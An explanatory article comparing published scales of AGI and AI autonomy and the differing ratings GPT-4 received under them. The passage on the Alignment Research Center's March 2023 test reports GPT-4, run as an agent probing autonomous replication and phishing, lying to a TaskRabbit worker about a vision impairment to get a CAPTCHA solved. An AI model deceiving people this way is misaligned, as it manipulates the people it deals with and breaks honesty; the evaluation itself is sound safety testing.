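# Why the same AI model gets different ratings under different AGI and autonomy level schemes

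## What a level placement is and which schemes are in use

Research groups and companies have published several scales that rank AI systems by how general, capable or autonomous they are, and the same system can get very different ratings on them. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, is an early artificial general intelligence (AGI) by one account, "Emerging AGI" by another, a stage-one chatbot by a third and 27% of the way to AGI by a fourth. These ratings look incompatible, but the people who made them were judging much the same abilities.

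A level scheme is a published set of ordered levels, or a score with a stated endpoint, for describing how general, capable or autonomous an AI system is. A placement is a claim that a system is at a particular level or score under a particular scheme. "GPT-4 is Emerging AGI" is a placement, but readers learn very little from it unless they know how the scheme defines "Emerging" and how anyone checked that GPT-4 fits the definition.

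### AGI, benchmarks, agents and autonomy

AGI has no agreed definition. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that the term caught on around the turn of the century among computer scientists who felt their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess and wanted a name for the older goal of a broadly capable machine. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, compares nine definitions of AGI or similar concepts. Shane Legg, a co-author who helped popularize the term, describes AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles described below, focuses on how efficiently a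 system learns skills it wasn't prepared for.

A system could satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. For example, a program trained on every current office job might beat most workers at most paid tasks, as OpenAI's definition requires, and still need a thousand attempts to learn a card game that a child learns in ten minutes.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A level scheme attaches a meaning to such scores, or to someone's overall judgement. Only some schemes come with a benchmark, which matters a lot for reproducing a placement.

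The term "agent" is even looser. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard definition and notes that the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI calls agents systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic calls them systems in which a language model directs its own processes and tool use. A useful broad definition, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), is software that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment, such as clicking buttons in a web browser. Autonomy is roughly how far such a system works without people directing it. Authors disagree about whether autonomy describes what the system can do or what its designers allow, and the autonomy scales differ on this too.

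### Scales of capability

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which Morris and colleagues first posted in November 2023, is a grid. The rows rank performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The two columns separate narrow systems, which do one clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, is rated level 4 in the narrow column, which doesn't measure its general ability.

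Level 0 is for things without AI, such as a calculator. At level 1, Emerging, a system equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled human. Level 2, Competent, requires performance at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults. The minimum rises to the 90th percentile for level 3, Expert, and the 99th for level 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso"). A level 5 system, Superhuman, outperforms all humans. The percentiles include only adults who have the skill being tested, so a system's English prose is compared with that of literate, fluent writers, not the general population. Moving from Emerging to Competent therefore changes the comparison group from unskilled to skilled people, as well as raising the standard.

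The general column sets a minimum level of performance that a system must reach on most tasks. A Competent AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and it may be Expert or better on some of them. Morris and colleagues rate potential, so a system need not be in use to receive a level, and they don't consider whether it is conscious or reasons like a human. They acknowledge that the grid is unfinished. They publish no test, do not list the tasks that make a system general, and do not fix the share of tasks it must pass. They say only that the share will probably be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities also vary from task to task. Their placements of example systems in the grid are approximate, and a second team could apply the same definitions and fill some cells differently.

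OpenAI's five stages became public in July 2024, when Bloomberg reported that the company had shown them to its staff. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* gives the wording of the company document. Chatbots are "AI with conversational language", reasoners have human-level problem-solving, agents can take actions, innovators can aid in invention, and organizations can do the work of an organization. TechCentral's reprint of the Bloomberg report describes two of these more fully. A reasoner solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate-level education but no tools, and an agent can act on a user's behalf for several days. Executives and other senior leaders at OpenAI drew up the list and considered it a work in progress.

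The stages describe different activities (talking, solving problems, acting, inventing and running an organization) rather than increasing amounts of one thing, so a system might conceivably manage a later stage before mastering an earlier one. The published wording also includes no tasks or success rate. Even the reference to a doctorate is less exact than it sounds, because a person with a doctorate may be hardly better than anyone else at "basic" problems. Axios suspected that "human-level problem solving" would be as hard to define as AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noted that the list never uses the term AGI, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would announce AGI at stage 5, stage 4 or a stage not yet written.

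Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a percentage in place of named levels. They count a system as AGI if it equals or surpasses a well-educated adult both in the range of its mental abilities ("versatility") and in how good it is at each ("proficiency"). To make this measurable they turn to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results by factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which scores rise and fall together. From the theory they take ten domains:

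- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving new problems without leaning on learned routines
- working memory
- long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information
- long-term memory retrieval, which includes not making things up
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed on simple tasks

Each domain is worth ten points, divided among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for example, consists of commonsense, science, social science, history and culture, worth two points each. The total is the AGI Score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

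Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth. They describe the battery as a large collection of well-defined tasks rather than a dataset that a computer can score. Anyone may assess a system by hand and add the best tests available at the time. This keeps the battery up to date, but two careful assessors may put different questions to the same system. The score leaves out physical skills. It also leaves out economically valuable specialized know-how, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn against reading it as a direct predictor of automation, so it differs greatly from the definition in OpenAI's charter.

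ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks with no named levels, but people often read its scores as a distance from AGI. Chollet published the first version in 2019 together with a definition of AGI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) restates that definition as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve novel problems it was not designed or trained to solve. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. One grid in each pair is a transformed copy of the other, and the test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as a sense of objects and simple geometry. *ARC-AGI Series*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, explains why they require so little knowledge. With unlimited training data, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any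 task, and that skill hides how well the system copes with something new.

The second version keeps the grids and makes the rules harder. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents the third version, which replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player must work out both the goal and how to reach it. For each level of a game, the foundation ranks the human testers who finished it by how few actions they used and takes a middle performer as the baseline, such as the third of four or five finishers. The system's score on that level is the baseline number of actions divided by the system's own number, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%; if it needs 100, it scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count more, with the fifth weighted five times as heavily as the first, and the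 final result is the average over all games. A full score in effect requires the system to match human efficiency on games it has never seen.

The foundation does not treat a high score as proof of AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) calls the benchmark "not an acid test for AGI". Chollet wrote soon afterwards that passing the first version shows some ability to adapt but reveals rather little about how close a system is to human intelligence (quoted in Willison, 2025). Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the third version, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a top score would not establish AGI, but an unsolved benchmark would show that AGI had not arrived. The, latter claim depends on the foundation's definition of AGI. Under OpenAI's charter, a system that does most paid work could count as AGI even if it is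 hopeless at unfamiliar games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related objection, that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. This objection applies less to the interactive games, which also require exploration and planning, but they still exclude language and learned knowledge by design.

### Scales of autonomy

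On the remaining scales, a higher level is not necessarily an achievement. Morris and colleagues supplement their grid with a second table, whose six levels describe how people and an AI system divide the work. At level 0 people do everything. At level 1 the AI is a tool for routine sub-tasks, at level 2 a consultant that takes on a substantive role when called on, and at level 3 an equal collaborator. At level 4, "AI as an Expert", the system drives the interaction while people guide it or do sub-tasks, and at level 5, "AI as an Agent", it is fully autonomous. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels but doesn't require their use, so the designers of a Competent AGI may still decide to offer it as a tool. Axios remarked that neither OpenAI's nor Google's five levels refer to systems acting on their own initiative, which is a fair description of DeepMind's performance levels but overlooks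 this second table in the same paper.

Feng and colleagues go further and treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. They define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they name each level after the role left to the user, who may be a person or another AI agent. To show the separation they hold the model, the tools and the request constant (the user wants help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and vary only the design:

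- At L1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does much of it while the agent suggests search queries or summarizes a report on demand.
- At L2 the user is a collaborator. Both can plan and work, and the user can edit the agent's plan or take over its tasks at any time.
- At L3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for preferences and expert knowledge but who may have no direct way to take control.
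- At L4 the user is an approver and hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature for a consequential step.
- At L5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The proposed test of an agent's autonomy level is an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and a standby user then gives it more and more help until it passes a chosen threshold. The level is determined by the least help the agent needs to pass, which depends heavily on how capable it is. An agent that could finish the work alone, but is designed to ask permission at every step, has low autonomy under the scheme's definition. It might still be placed at a high level by the test, unless the testers count the permissions it requests as help.

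Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the scale that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars. The levels depend on how much the system can do without its principal, the person or group it acts for. At A.0 it acts only as the principal dictates. An A.1 system automates a single task, and an A.2 system automates several while the principal stays ready to take control. At A.3 it performs most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4 it performs every task independently in certain circumstances and needs oversight in others, and at A.5 it needs no oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider A.5 undesirable except under strict conditions, because it means the principal has lost control.

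Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one of four dimensions. The others are efficacy (how much a system can change its surroundings, and how consequential those surroundings are), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and generality. They combine the four into an "agentic profile" rather than adding them up. They understand autonomy as a capacity to act without external direction, so the permission-seeking agent in the previous example could rank high on their scale and low on Feng and colleagues' scale, even if both groups agreed on how it behaves.

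The numbering invites confusion, because most of these ladders stop at 5.

| Level | Levels of AGI, performance | Levels of AGI, autonomy | OpenAI's five stages | User-role levels (L1 to L5) | Driving-style scale (A.0 to A.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | No AI | none | none | No autonomy |
| 1 | Emerging | AI as a tool | Chatbots | User as operator | Restricted |
| 2 | Competent | AI as a consultant | Reasoners | User as collaborator | Partial |
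| 3 | Expert | AI as a collaborator | Agents | User as consultant | Intermediate |
| 4 | Exceptional | AI as an expert | Innovators | User as approver | High |
| 5 | Superhuman | AI as an agent | Organizations | User as observer | Full |

"Level 3" can thus mean five different things. The names of the levels also vary in meaning between schemes. "Consultant" refers to the machine in one scheme and the human in another, and "agent" is the middle level on OpenAI's list but the top level in DeepMind's autonomy table.

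### The parts of a placement

A placement looks like a single fact about a system, but it has eight parts, and most announcements mention two or three of them.

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thing rated | The model alone, a product built on it, or the model inside a test setup (the software, tools, memory and settings around it) | A language model with web browsing and code execution |
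| Property ranked | The quality that the levels put in order | Task performance, learning efficiency, user involvement |
| Tasks | What the system had to do | Grid puzzles, or questions from ten cognitive domains |
| Comparison group | The people whose performance the level refers to | Unskilled humans, skilled adults, well-educated adults |
| Pass mark | How well, and on what share of tasks, the system must do | The 50th percentile on most tasks |
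| Aggregation rule | The method that turns many results into one level or score | The sum of ten equally weighted domains |
| Rater | Whoever made the judgement | The developer, an outside tester, a scheme's own authors |
| Date | When the rating took place, and so which version of the system, the test and the scheme it concerns | A score on ARC-AGI-2, before ARC-AGI-3 existed |

Some parts of a placement can be empty. The user-role levels need no comparison group, since they describe an arrangement between a user and an agent rather than performance relative to other people. OpenAI's published stages have no stated tasks or aggregation rule, which is a more serious gap because whoever applies the scheme has to fill it by judgement.

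Two placements can differ in any of the eight parts even when the raters agree about what the system did. Suppose a company sells an assistant that writes reports as well as the median professional, forgets everything between sessions, and lets its user edit the plan or take over at any time. A rater who tests only report-writing could call it Competent in DeepMind's narrow column. A second rater, using the ten-domain battery, scores it zero for long-term memory storage and below 100% overall. A third looks at how the user and the assistant divide the work and calls it L2.

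A difference in just one of the eight parts can change the level a system gets. Suppose two raters use the same test and the same answers, but one asks whether the system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults and the other asks whether it reaches the 90th. A performance that passes for the first rater may fail for the second. The raters disagree about the system itself, or about how they judged its answers, only if all eight parts match and the levels still differ. It makes sense to check the thing rated first, because ratings of two different systems don't conflict.

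## How GPT-4 was placed by each scheme

Readers can check a placement more easily when all placements of the same system are in one list. Each entry needs the source, the date, the object rated, the verdict, the evidence, and a note on whether the source names the system or somebody made the connection later. GPT-4 probably has more placements than any other model. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. By October 2025, seven groups had published a verdict on GPT-4 or on a family of systems that seems to include it.

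### Two hands-on tests in March 2023

In March 2023, researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, released a paper on their experiments with an early version of GPT-4, called "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". The team, led by Sébastien Bubeck, called the model "a significant step towards AGI", as Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) reported. Baum and Villasenor (2023), in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?*, quote the team's definition of AGI, which covers any system with broad capabilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at or above human level. Bubeck's team reported that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology without special prompting, and that its performance was strikingly close to that of humans. They concluded that it could reasonably be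 viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. The word "incomplete" implies that GPT-4 did not fully meet the team's own definition.

The evidence came from trials that the researchers devised and judged themselves. In one, they asked GPT-4 how to stack an assortment of objects. Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* quotes the end of the answer, which was to stand a nail on the cap of an empty, closed bottle with its flat end down and its point up. The arrangement is sensible, but GPT-4 added that the sharp tip would stop the nail from rolling or sliding off, which makes no sense when the tip points up. Judges could disagree about whether to pass the answer despite the faulty explanation, because an informal trial has no pass mark.

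Outsiders could not repeat the trials because the team used a version that OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned (trained further to adjust its behaviour) to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. A critic in the same article pointed out that the researchers themselves had called their approach subjective and informal. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called the paper an example of companies "co-opting the research paper format into P.R. pitches". The choice of title gives Sap's complaint some support. Bubeck and Peter Lee, who led research at Microsoft, were unsure how to describe what they had seen, and they chose "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. The trials are still decent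 evidence that an early GPT-4 could do a surprising variety of things, but much weaker evidence of how reliably it did them.

The other test from that month was about autonomy. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit with no connection to the ARC-AGI puzzles, early access to several versions of GPT-4. The center wanted to know whether the model could acquire resources and set up copies of itself without human help, which is called autonomous replication. A language model only produces text, so the testers put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They looked at whether this program, running on a cloud service with a small amount of money and a language model account, could earn more money, copy itself and make itself more robust.

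They also tried parts of the problem separately, such as running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. In the best-known trial, GPT-4 needed a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, GPT-4 wrote that it should make up an excuse, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzle.

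Despite that episode, the testers found GPT-4 ineffective at the task as a whole, and OpenAI concluded that the model was probably not yet capable of replicating autonomously. The conclusion was tentative because the testers could not fine-tune the model for the task and never had the version that OpenAI released, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems. In a follow-up later that year, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave several agents 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest, but the researchers warned that this did not rule out success by agents in the near future. ARC Evals, the center's evaluation team (now called METR), described the work as a pilot for the safety evaluations that larger models would need.

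Neither round of testing gave GPT-4 a level on any of the autonomy scales. Converting the results into a level would be guesswork, because a system could book travel or repair software unaided and still be unable to keep itself running on a rented server.

### Generality against performance, late 2023

In October 2023 the debate turned to what "general" should mean. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a former Google research director now at Stanford, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the leading language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI.

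Agüera y Arcas and Norvig contrast the leading language models with narrow systems. Deep Blue only played chess, and MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. Even a narrow system with several skills has only those its engineers planned for. The language models cover any topic that people have written about online, perform many kinds of task, handle images as well as text, and converse in dozens of languages. They are also capable of in-context learning, which means they can attempt a new task from a description or a few worked examples, without further training. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig find this ability especially meaningful because it extends a model's range from the tasks in its training data to any task that someone can describe. They compare the models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. Today's computers are far faster and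 more reliable and have far more memory, but people still recognize ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it for such varied work.

They admit that the models invent citations and court cases, perpetuate biases and make simple arithmetic mistakes. In their view, fixing every such flaw, including those that people share, would mean building a superintelligence, which is a separate project. They also accept that exam results can overstate a model's abilities. A person who passes a law exam usually has many related skills that the exam doesn't test, whereas developers may have tuned a model to that type of question. Their case therefore doesn't depend on results like GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile score on a bar exam. Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher whom Baum and Villasenor quote, had made a similar point about systems like ChatGPT. He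 thought they led people to "mistake performance for competence".

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that, on better metrics, general intelligence increases continuously as models grow, but also that a meaningful discontinuity separates narrow systems from general ones. These claims are in tension, though both can be true if the tasks a system can attempt change abruptly while its performance on them improves gradually. In that case, a system could be general while doing many things badly.

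Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, replied about a week later in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). He called the claim one of many premature announcements, going back to Marvin Minsky's reported belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in one summer. Marcus's definition of AGI requires reliability comparable to a human's, so a model that often invents facts does not meet it, however many topics it covers.

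In reply, Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but insist on pairing it with a measure of performance. They argue that if a model can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct, its generality is not yet good enough. They would put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI at the "Emerging" level of their own scheme.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's usage captures the large difference between GPT-4 and Deep Blue, but it is little help to a firm deciding whether to let GPT-4 keep its accounts. The DeepMind team's demand for reliability is a better guide for that decision, because a bookkeeper who attempts every task but gets a fifth of them wrong is not competent.

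In a paper published in November 2023, Morris and colleagues rated frontier language models as they stood that September. They judged the models Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that depend on getting facts right. Because a system's general level depends on what it achieves across most tasks, they placed the models at level 1, "Emerging AGI". The models would move up once they reached the Competent standard on a broader set of tasks. The narrow column of the grid also lists language models as Competent at short essays and simple code, so the same model has two ratings even within this one scheme.

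Morris and colleagues do not include GPT-4 among their examples of Emerging AGI, which are ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini. (Google launched Gemini only in December 2023, so the team probably added it after the original assessment.) ChatGPT is a product, and in 2023 it ran on GPT-4 only for paying users. Morris and colleagues blur this distinction between product and model when they list GPT-4 among the models that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call AGI, since the two men's essay names ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind* put a model like GPT-4 at level 1. That rating is a reasonable inference, since GPT-4 was plainly a frontier language model in September 2023.

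Assigning GPT-4 an autonomy level takes even more guesswork. In their second table, Morris and colleagues give summarizing documents with a language model as an example of level 2, "AI as a consultant". They consider level 2 a likely use of an Emerging AGI and level 3, "AI as a collaborator", a possible use. GPT-4 could therefore be at either level, or at level 1 in a product that uses it only to correct grammar.

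### "Embryonic AGI" and stage one, 2024

The survey *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-4 as the example for the lowest of its three levels. (This Feng is not the one behind the user-role levels.) Level 1, Embryonic AGI, is for systems that match or beat people on specific benchmark tasks. Level 2, Superhuman AGI, is for systems that can fully replace people in real-world tasks without human intervention. Level 3, Ultimate AGI, is for systems that can also improve themselves with no human involvement.

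"Embryonic" covers a much wider range than "Emerging". A system that performed as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks would rise to Competent AGI on DeepMind's grid, but it would remain Embryonic on the three-level scheme for as long as it needed people to check its work. A forecaster who used only the three-level scheme would see no change during the step that Morris and colleagues think may bring rapid social change.

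There is little evidence for the Embryonic placement. Feng, Jin and colleagues describe GPT-4's language abilities as often equal or superior to people's, and they cite the "Sparks" paper to show that AI is now at this level in many domains. Their scheme also builds on principles from Morris and colleagues, so their rating should not count as a third independent opinion. The placement is also somewhat at odds with the "Sparks" paper. Under their criteria, a level 1 (Embryonic) system does not yet generalize knowledge across domains or adapt to new situations with minimal human help, but Bubeck's team had been impressed by GPT-4's success with new problems in many fields.

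In July 2024, OpenAI executives told an all-hands meeting that they believed the company was on the first level of its scale, the kind of conversational AI then available, and on the cusp of the second, "Reasoners", according to a Bloomberg report carried in OODA Loop's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward human level problem solving* (2024). The report doesn't assign a level to GPT-4 itself. Axios noted that OpenAI's latest product at the time was GPT-4o, a newer model that combined text and images. If the company's mid-2024 products were still on the first level, the original GPT-4 can hardly have been higher, so it is safe to infer that GPT-4 as a chatbot was on the first level too.

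The placement is less certain for systems that developers could build on GPT-4. At the same meeting, OpenAI's leaders demonstrated a research project that used GPT-4 and, according to an unnamed person familiar with the discussion, showed what the company considered human-like reasoning. OpenAI's short definition of stage three, "systems that can take actions", could also fit the Alignment Research Center's version of GPT-4, which had run code and hired a worker in early 2023. Only the longer description, an agent that can act for a user over several days, clearly excludes that version.

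OpenAI published no test results to support its stage-one rating. Goldman suspected the rating was strategic, because a company "on the verge" of the next level appears neither to lag behind nor to leap ahead unnecessarily. The rating could still be right, and it was a modest claim for a company whose chatbot already had a worldwide audience. But outsiders had no way to check the claim that OpenAI was "on the cusp" of the next level.

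### A score given two and a half years later

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% in October 2025, when the model was long out of date. They identify it as "GPT-4 (2023)", so readers don't have to infer the placement, and they describe the tasks behind the score. Their ten domains come from research on human abilities that predates language models, which makes it harder to suspect them of choosing categories to suit the result. GPT-4 scored zero in four domains: on-the-spot reasoning, long-term memory storage, vision and hearing.

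The label is still not quite exact. Hendrycks and colleagues say GPT-4 could not perceive images, but when OpenAI introduced the model, it showed GPT-4 explaining what was odd about a photograph of a man ironing clothes on a moving taxi. At first the public could use GPT-4 only with text, and OpenAI released image input later in 2023. The zero for vision therefore fits the text-only version, and a rater who used the later version might have given it a somewhat higher total.

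### Which verdicts conflict

| Source | Date | Exact object rated | Verdict | Kind of evidence | Stated or inferred for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck's team at Microsoft ("Sparks") | March 2023 | An early GPT-4, before safety fine-tuning | Early, incomplete AGI | Trials devised and judged by the researchers | Stated, for the early version |
| Alignment Research Center | March 2023 | Early versions of GPT-4 inside a program that could run code | Ineffective at autonomous replication (no level) | Outside hands-on test | Stated for those versions, inferred for the released one |
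| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | October 2023 | Frontier models such as ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude | Already AGI | Argument from the models' known abilities | Inferred |
| Morris and colleagues | November 2023 | Frontier language models, with ChatGPT as an example | Emerging AGI | Estimate against written definitions | Inferred |
| Feng, Jin and colleagues | 2024 | GPT-4, version not given | Embryonic AGI | Literature survey that cites "Sparks" | Stated |
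| OpenAI's leaders, in OODA Loop | July 2024 | The company's position at the time | Stage one, close to stage two | Leaders' own judgement | Inferred |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | October 2025 | "GPT-4 (2023)", treated as unable to see images | AGI Score of 27% | Tasks in ten cognitive domains | Stated |

Most of these ratings are compatible. The same system can hold a conversation (stage one), do most tasks about as well as an unskilled person (Emerging), beat people on some benchmarks (Embryonic), score 27 out of 100 on a set of cognitive tasks, and fail to copy itself across the internet. Calling it "early, incomplete AGI" adds little to that description except optimism about the model's future development.

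Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that GPT-4 was already AGI conflicts with the other ratings mostly because they define AGI differently, and further tests of GPT-4 would not settle which definition to use. They acknowledge the same errors that lead Morris and colleagues not to rate GPT-4 higher. In July 2023, Baum and Villasenor judged that the systems of the day were nowhere near AGI. They used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which refers to most economically valuable work, and compared it with a list of the ten most common jobs in the United States, including cashier, janitor and construction worker. Most of those jobs need far more manual dexterity than any robot had.

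Some disagreement about the model itself remains. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that frontier models perform competently at nearly any measurable information task that people can do. Morris and colleagues say that the models reach the Competent level at only some tasks. Part of this difference comes from the word "competently", for which the essay sets no standard, while DeepMind's scheme requires the performance of the median skilled adult. GPT-4's results in mathematics show how much the standard can change the rating. OpenAI reported that the model scored around the 90th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, but in the bottom fifth on the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition. Both "close to human level" and "Emerging" are defensible summaries of these results.

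The sources disagree most sharply about new problems. Bubeck's team reported that GPT-4 solved them across many fields, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made success at unfamiliar tasks central to their case, but Hendrycks and colleagues found its on-the-spot reasoning negligible. Different ideas of "new" explain some of this. For Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, a task is new if nobody trained the model to do it, such as writing a poem about cats in the style of Hemingway. Hendrycks and colleagues want problems that a test-taker cannot solve with learned routines alone, such as working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. The difference in GPT-4 versions may also explain some of it. The rest is a factual disagreement about how well GPT-4 could reason. Here the 2025 result from Hendrycks and colleagues deserves more weight, because other people can try the tasks. A direct comparison would require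 giving those tasks to the early version that Microsoft used, which outside researchers could not examine.

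## Establishing what was rated: a model, a product or a test setup

People usually attach a rating to a model's name, but a model always runs within a larger system. A language model takes in text or images and produces text. Other software controls what it receives, which tools it can use, how much of its earlier work it sees again, and when a person can step in. Developers set these conditions differently for each product, and testers set them again for each test. For example, the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 inside a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. The model was nearly the same as the one in a chat window, but the system being rated was very different.

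### One agent at five levels

Autonomy ratings depend on these decisions by design. In the economic research task that Feng and colleagues use to explain the user-role levels, the model, tools and computer stay the same and only the user's role changes, including their role in the research plan.

At L1 the user writes the plan. At L2 the agent drafts the plan and the user edits it directly, perhaps leaving the reading to the agent but keeping the data analysis. At L3 the user can only ask for changes, and the agent revises the plan. At L4 the agent shows the user its plan but starts work without waiting for comments. At L5 the agent plans, revises and finishes the report by itself.

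The agents differ in the same ways when they meet obstacles. When a paywall blocks an article, the L2 agent tells the user, who decides whether the article is worth the trouble. The L4 agent asks for a password where it finds a login screen and ignores whatever it still can't open. The L5 agent keeps trying other approaches or changes its plan to avoid the problem.

None of this makes the model better or worse at economics. A developer could move the agent from L2 to L4 by removing an "edit plan" button and changing the rules about when to stop and ask. Capability doesn't determine the level, but it affects how useful each version is. A weak model left alone at L5 may produce a poor report. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the power that tools provide. An agent that can only use a calculator has little power, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background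 without supervision.

The five versions are sketches that nobody built and measured. They show that one model could support any of the levels, but not whether real products vary this much.

### Levels of real products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the user-role levels, which Feng also devised, to 30 agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. Twelve were chat applications, five were browser agents and 13 were platforms for automating business tasks. The researchers worked from documentation, websites, demos and published papers. They opened accounts to look at the interfaces where they could, but they did not test how the agents behaved. At least one other researcher reviewed each entry. The developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

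| Product or group | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-first assistants, such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT | L1 to L3 | The assistant carries out one set of actions, then waits for the next message |
| ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites for the user | L2 to L4 | The user must approve sensitive steps, such as paying at a checkout |
| Browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet | L4 to L5 | The user has little chance to step in once the task has begun |
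| HubSpot Breeze, while a business designs an agent | L1 to L3 | People fill in templates and choose what needs approval |
| HubSpot Breeze, once the agent is running | L5 | A change in a database can start the agent without anyone present |

A single product can cover most of the scale. Staufer and colleagues give the example of a chat product that operates at L1 in ordinary conversation and at L3 to L5 in "deep research", a mode in which the agent searches many sources and writes a report. Two reviewers could correctly rate that product L1 and L5 if they assessed different modes.

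Almost all 30 agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. HubSpot Breeze, a business agent that starts work unprompted, uses only OpenAI's models. OpenAI's models also run a chatbot that waits after every message, though the exact versions may differ. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about a product's autonomy from knowing only that it uses GPT.

Public documents are a better basis for these levels than they would be for a capability rating. A manual can show whether a product has an approval step or a stop button, but it is less reliable on how often the agent pauses or whether it pauses at the right moments. The range for browser agents also rests on few cases, because Staufer and colleagues name only two of the five, Comet and Browser Use's agent, as giving users no way to step in during a task. For platforms that let customers build agents, they assessed the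 most capable version a customer could readily set up, so a cautious customer's agent might belong several levels lower.

Ratings from different autonomy scales are not interchangeable either. To decide which agents to include, Staufer and colleagues treat level A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale as equivalent to L2. The match is loose, because an A.3 system does most tasks independently and needs a person's input for critical decisions. That sounds at least as much like L3, where the agent consults its user.

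### Four profiles, with the configuration in the name

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid part of the naming problem by including the configuration in the label. They rate "ChatGPT-3.5 (stand-alone chat completion)" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tool use)", alongside DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo and Waymo's self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
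| Waymo | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |

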